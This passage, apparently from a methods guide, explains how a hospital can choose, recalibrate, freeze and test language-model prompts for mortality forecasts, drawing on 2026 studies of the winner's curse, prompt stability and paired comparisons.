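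However, choosing a prompt by applying a proper score to the raw forecasts can also select a poor one. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models whether images were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same question. For each model, they picked the wording with the best logarithmic score on labelled training images. For two models, the winning prompt ranked images worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.432 and 0.366. With these prompts, the models made more mistakes than with a typical prompt but were less confident in them, and the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

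The solution is to recalibrate each candidate prompt's predictions before scoring them. Recalibration can usually fix poor calibration but not poor ranking, so the hospital wants the prompt that performs best after recalibration. Weng and colleagues did this with five-fold cross-validation, fitting the correction on four-fifths of the cases, scoring the remaining fifth, and rotating until every case had a score. Choosing the prompt and correction together gave an average logarithmic loss of 0.546 on new images from the same collection (lower is better), compared with 0.566 for the recalibrated average of all 15 prompts and 0.624 for the raw average.

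On a different collection of images, the order reversed, with the single prompt scoring 0.680 and the recalibrated average 0.651. A hospital that expects its future patients to differ from its past ones therefore has a reason to include an average over several wordings among the candidates, although each forecast would then require several model calls. Because the study used images and human-written prompts, it supports the method of selection more than any particular number.

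### Twenty equal prompts and a lucky winner

Suppose a model writes 20 prompts, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, and the hospital tests them all on 100 patients, 20 of whom died. With so few patients, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.067, so some prompts will score well above 0.75 by luck. The hospital picks the prompt with the highest score.

The expected size of that score depends on how similar the prompts' errors are. All 20 prompts forecast the same patients, and an unusually easy group of patients raises every score together. This shared luck doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts does, so if A is the true AUROC, SE its standard error and ρ the correlation between the prompts' errors, then

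expected best score ≈ A + κ × SE × √(1 − ρ).

Here κ is the expected maximum of independent standard normal draws, one per prompt, and equals 1.87 for 20 prompts. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would appear to score 0.75 + 1.87 × 0.067 ≈ 0.88. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is more plausible for rewrites of one prompt, it would appear to score about 0.81.

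| Patients (deaths) | Standard error | Best of 20, independent errors | Best of 20, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20) | 0.067 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 500 (100) | 0.030 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 (200) | 0.021 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Choosing the luckiest of several equally good candidates does no harm until its score is compared with the plain prompt's. If the plain prompt has a true AUROC of 0.78, it will score 0.78 on average, while the winning candidate will score 0.81, so the hospital would usually replace a better prompt with a worse one.

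Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a model with the same separation of shared and individual errors, and extend it to candidates that really differ. If the true AUROCs have a standard deviation of s, and e is the individual part of the standard error, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

s² / (s² + e²).

With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.8, e is 0.030. If s is 0.02, only about 31% of the lead is real. With 500 patients, e falls to 0.013 and about 69% of the lead is real. Testing on more patients therefore improves both the estimate and the choice of prompt.

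Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. A program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a selection set, which stayed the same throughout, and the researchers tested the resulting instructions on 600 other items. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on the other items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

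GEPA, the optimizer that has a model diagnose errors and rewrite the prompt, also overstated its gains. Starting from an already good prompt and using 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, but the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The reported gains come from the scores GEPA uses internally to choose prompts. The improvements its developers published were measured on separate test sets.

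Other experiments point the same way:

- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) calculated that the best of 20 candidates on 50 mathematics problems would typically appear 6.2 points better than the original even if none of them were.
- In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 12 of 17 optimized prompts improved on the validation cases, but three of those 12 got worse on the test cases.
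- *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared two prompts that tied at 16 correct answers out of 24, then differed by about ten answers on 120 new examples.

All of these experiments measured accuracy rather than AUROC or calibration. But the weakness comes from noise in the selection score, so a search on Brier scores would have it too.

Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting rewrites, including a conventional significance test, but none reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored better. The significance test lost most of the available gain on question sorting. Scoring the first and last prompts on only 64 unused items removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. The hospital therefore needs a separate, much larger final test.

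Stopping the rewriting early also helps. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite often improved a one-sentence instruction, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. Trying fewer candidates also reduces the inflation. With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.8, the best of five equally good prompts would appear about 0.035 better than it is, compared with 0.056 for the best of 20.

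### Which prompts to put forward

A study of psychiatric records gives some guidance on which candidate prompts to include. In *clickBrick prompt engineering*, Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026) had two models read admission notes and decide whether each of 12 problems, such as depression or suicidality, was present. Experts built the prompts in layers, starting with a bare question and adding a professional role, a definition, worked examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Three raters had independently labelled the 100 notes used for comparison.

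No prompt was best for every problem. With Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning did best on seven of the 12 problems, but a prompt with three examples beat it significantly on aggression and self-harm, and the bare question did better for suicidality. A more elaborate reasoning prompt, which had done well in earlier research, came last on three problems. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was less sensitive to the prompt's wording, and its best prompt beat the bare question only for depression.

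Llama's average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 76.4% with the bare question to 82.8% with the best prompt for each problem. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose and scored the prompts on the same 100 notes. The headline improvement of 26.5 points is even less informative for a hospital, because it compares the best prompts with the worst, some of which contained deliberate typing errors.

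The researchers also looked for evidence beyond those notes by using the models' answers on 2,520 admissions to predict each patient's main diagnosis at discharge. With Llama, answers from the best prompts gave 76.2% on the same measure, compared with 71.9% for the worst. This suggests that the better prompts extracted more information, but the test did not compare them with the bare question. Verhees and colleagues warn that automatically generated prompts could overfit a small labelled sample, and call for rigorous external validation.

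The layered design is useful even though the task was reading notes rather than forecasting. If a generated prompt consists of a role, a checklist and a warning, the hospital can compare versions with and without each part to see which part affects performance. It should always include the plain prompt in the comparison. The hospital should also run a new comparison before using a prompt chosen for one outcome, such as death, to predict another, such as readmission.

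### Prefer prompts that survive rewording

Two candidate prompts with similar scores may differ in how much rephrasing them changes the model's answers. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) at Century Health, a company that extracts information from medical records, built a prompt search that takes this into account. They used three tasks: judging whether a patient's chart supports a doctor's request, judging whether a model's response agrees with clinicians, and identifying which type of multiple sclerosis a note documents.

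In each round, a model wrote three paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program measured the *flip rate*, the share of answers that changed between the original and its paraphrases. A model then received examples of wrong and unstable answers and wrote new prompts. One version of the search selected prompts for accuracy alone, and the other gave equal weight to accuracy and a low flip rate. The table shows their results in that order.

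| Task | Model | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request supported | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% → 4.7% | 82.7% → 78.7% |
| Request supported | Llama 4 Maverick | 30.9% → 3.6% | 63.3% → 52.7% |
| Request supported | GPT-OSS-20B | 24.9% → 24.2% | 65.3% → 64.7% |
| Response correct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% → 1.8% | 68.0% → 65.3% |
| Response correct | Llama 4 Maverick | 22.9% → 16.9% | 60.7% → 57.3% |
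| Response correct | GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% → 26.2% | 58.0% → 53.3% |
| Sclerosis type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 84.0% |
| Sclerosis type | Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% → 19.6% | 76.7% → 68.0% |
| Sclerosis type | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% → 15.6% | 87.3% → 88.0% |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine combinations, from an average of about 21% to 13%. Accuracy fell in seven, and by 3.7 points on average. The researchers used only 50 cases per run and repeated each run three times, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. The search also used a single small evaluation set, so the winner's curse may have inflated the accuracies.

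The largest gain in stability deserves some suspicion. Llama 4 Maverick's answers about whether the chart supports a request almost stopped flipping, but its accuracy on this yes-or-no question fell to 52.7%. A model can avoid flipping by always giving the same answer. Similarly, a mortality prompt that produces a forecast of 0.2 for every patient would be perfectly stable but have an AUROC of 0.5. The hospital should therefore use stability to choose between candidates with similar Brier scores, and should not accept worse ranking to get more stable forecasts.

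To adapt flip rates to probabilities, the hospital can count the patients whose forecast crosses 0.25 when the wording changes, which requires no outcomes. A model's confidence in an answer is not a reliable sign of that answer's stability. In a separate test, Kolbeinsson and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.20 between the two.

### Freeze the system, then test once

After choosing a candidate prompt, the hospital uses the recalibration set to fit one correction for that prompt and another for the plain prompt. It then freezes everything that could change a forecast: the wording, the layout of the record, the exact model version and settings, the method of reading out a probability, the number of runs per patient, and the two corrections. It also writes down the planned comparison and the largest loss it would tolerate, such as a drop of 0.03 in AUROC.

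Freezing a commercial model is harder than freezing a prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* points out that many providers don't fully document changes to their systems. To detect changes, the hospital can repeat its forecasts for the same small set of reference patients at regular intervals. If the forecasts move by more than they normally vary between repeated runs, something in the system has changed.

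Testing once means making one planned comparison on the final patients. If the generated prompt performs worse, the hospital may not reword it and retest it on the same patients, because that would make them another selection set.

### The final comparison

Both prompts are tested on the same 1,000 patients, so the comparison should be paired. If each prompt has an AUROC of about 0.75, the standard error of each AUROC is 0.021. Treating the two AUROCs as independent gives a margin of error of about ±0.06 for their difference. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, a paired analysis reduces the margin to about ±0.026.

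A paired bootstrap is the most flexible method:

1. Draw 1,000 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep each patient's two forecasts and outcome together.
2. Calculate the difference between the prompts in AUROC, Brier score and any other measure.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

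The DeLong test does the same for AUROC without resampling. For each patient who died, it calculates the share of survivors with a lower forecast, counting ties as half. In the ten-patient example, patient A's share falls from 7/7 with the plain prompt to 6/7 with the merged risk tiers, B's rises from 5.5/7 to 6/7, and C's falls from 4/7 to 2.5/7. The average of these changes, −0.095, is the change in AUROC. The test uses how much the changes vary between patients, along with the matching variation for survivors, to calculate how much of the average could be due to chance.

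Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*. They used essays that British children wrote at age 11 to predict symptoms of depression at 23. On 1,446 test cases, a logistic regression on six childhood facts, such as sex and teachers' ratings of behaviour, reached an AUROC of 0.737. The best of seven fine-tuned language models reached 0.670, and four larger models without fine-tuning reached 0.541 to 0.569. The confidence intervals of five fine-tuned models overlapped with the regression's, but the regression did significantly better than all seven in paired DeLong tests. Five of those seven differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. A hospital that includes more than one generated prompt in the final test needs a similar correction.

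These models' Brier scores differed little because only 6.8% of the test cases were positive. The regression scored 0.060, compared with 0.063 or 0.064 for the four untrained models and 0.064 for predicting the base rate for everyone.

The hospital should report the calibration intercept, slope and full curve for both prompts, before and after correction. Van Calster and colleagues advise against relying on a significance test of calibration, which can miss serious errors in small samples and flag trivial ones in very large samples. They also recommend plotting the forecasts separately for patients with and without the event, which would reveal merged forecasts.

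Net benefit measures whether the forecasts lead to better decisions at a threshold of 0.25. If 20% of patients die, visiting everyone has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.8/3 = −0.067, and visiting no one has a net benefit of zero. A prompt that scores below zero on this ward is therefore worse than visiting no one. An advantage of 0.01 over the plain prompt is equivalent to one more needed visit per 100 patients, with no increase in needless ones.

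The hospital should repeat these checks for each demographic group, because good average calibration can hide forecasts that are too high for one group and too low for another, which could lead to unfair treatment. Results for small groups will be imprecise. If a group includes 100 of the test patients, of whom 20 died, the margin of error for its AUROC is about ±0.13. The group's true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, so an average forecast of 20% could be too high or too low without the test revealing it. Finding no significant difference is then not evidence that the forecasts perform equally well across groups, and the hospital should keep collecting outcomes for the small group. Verhees and colleagues could not assess such biases in their study and recommend doing so before any real-world use.

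Finally, the test result should not depend on one lucky run. When Kua and colleagues trained each language model five times, one ranked first in three runs and last in another. Forecasts from a prompted model vary less, but they still change between runs. If the hospital will use a single run per patient, it should repeat the whole test several times and report the average and spread of the results. If it will average five runs for each patient, it should test that averaged forecast.

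### Acting on the result

In the table, "worse" means the loss is larger than the hospital decided to tolerate, and "no worse" means the confidence interval rules out such a loss. Calibration refers to the raw forecasts.

| Generated prompt compared with the plain one | Action |
|---|---|
| Ranking worse, calibration no worse | Keep the plain prompt. Check the generated one for merged forecasts, misleading checklist items or a changed outcome before writing another. |
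| Calibration worse, ranking no worse | Use the generated prompt only with its correction, and only if the corrected forecasts passed the final test and have a higher net benefit than the plain prompt's corrected ones. |
| Both worse | Discard the generated prompt. |
| Neither worse, with a clear gain in ranking or net benefit | Adopt the generated prompt, with its own correction if that helped. |
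| Neither worse, with no clear gain | Keep the plain prompt, which is shorter and easier to check. |
| Intervals too wide to tell | Keep the plain prompt and collect more outcomes. |

The plain prompt has to pass the test even where the table favours it. If neither prompt has a higher net benefit than visiting everyone or no one, the hospital should use neither. If a conventional model does better on the same patients, the hospital should use that instead.

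### When to test again

A prompt needs a new test after any edit, however harmless it looks, because Salem and colleagues found that some rewordings matter far more than others. It also needs one after a change to the model version, the record layout or the method of extracting the probability. Changing the threshold takes less work, because the hospital can recalculate the net benefit from forecasts it already has.

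New kinds of patients are also a reason to test. Weng and colleagues set thresholds so that their models wrongly flagged at most 5% of safe images in one collection. In another collection, the recalibrated models wrongly flagged 17% to 20% of safe images. A hospital that opens a trauma unit or takes over another hospital's patients could see a similar rise in false alarms.

Gradual changes are harder to notice, so the hospital should keep comparing expected and actual deaths. If the forecasts for 500 new patients add up to 100 deaths, chance alone would rarely produce fewer than about 82 or more than about 118. A count outside that range should trigger a full test.

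Fewer deaths than expected might also mean that the specialist team's visits are saving patients. Recalibrating to the new death rate would then lower the forecasts for the very patients who need the visits, so the hospital has to record who was visited and account for the visits before changing the correction. Each new test also needs patients who arrived after the previous test, because the earlier test patients have already influenced the choice of prompt.
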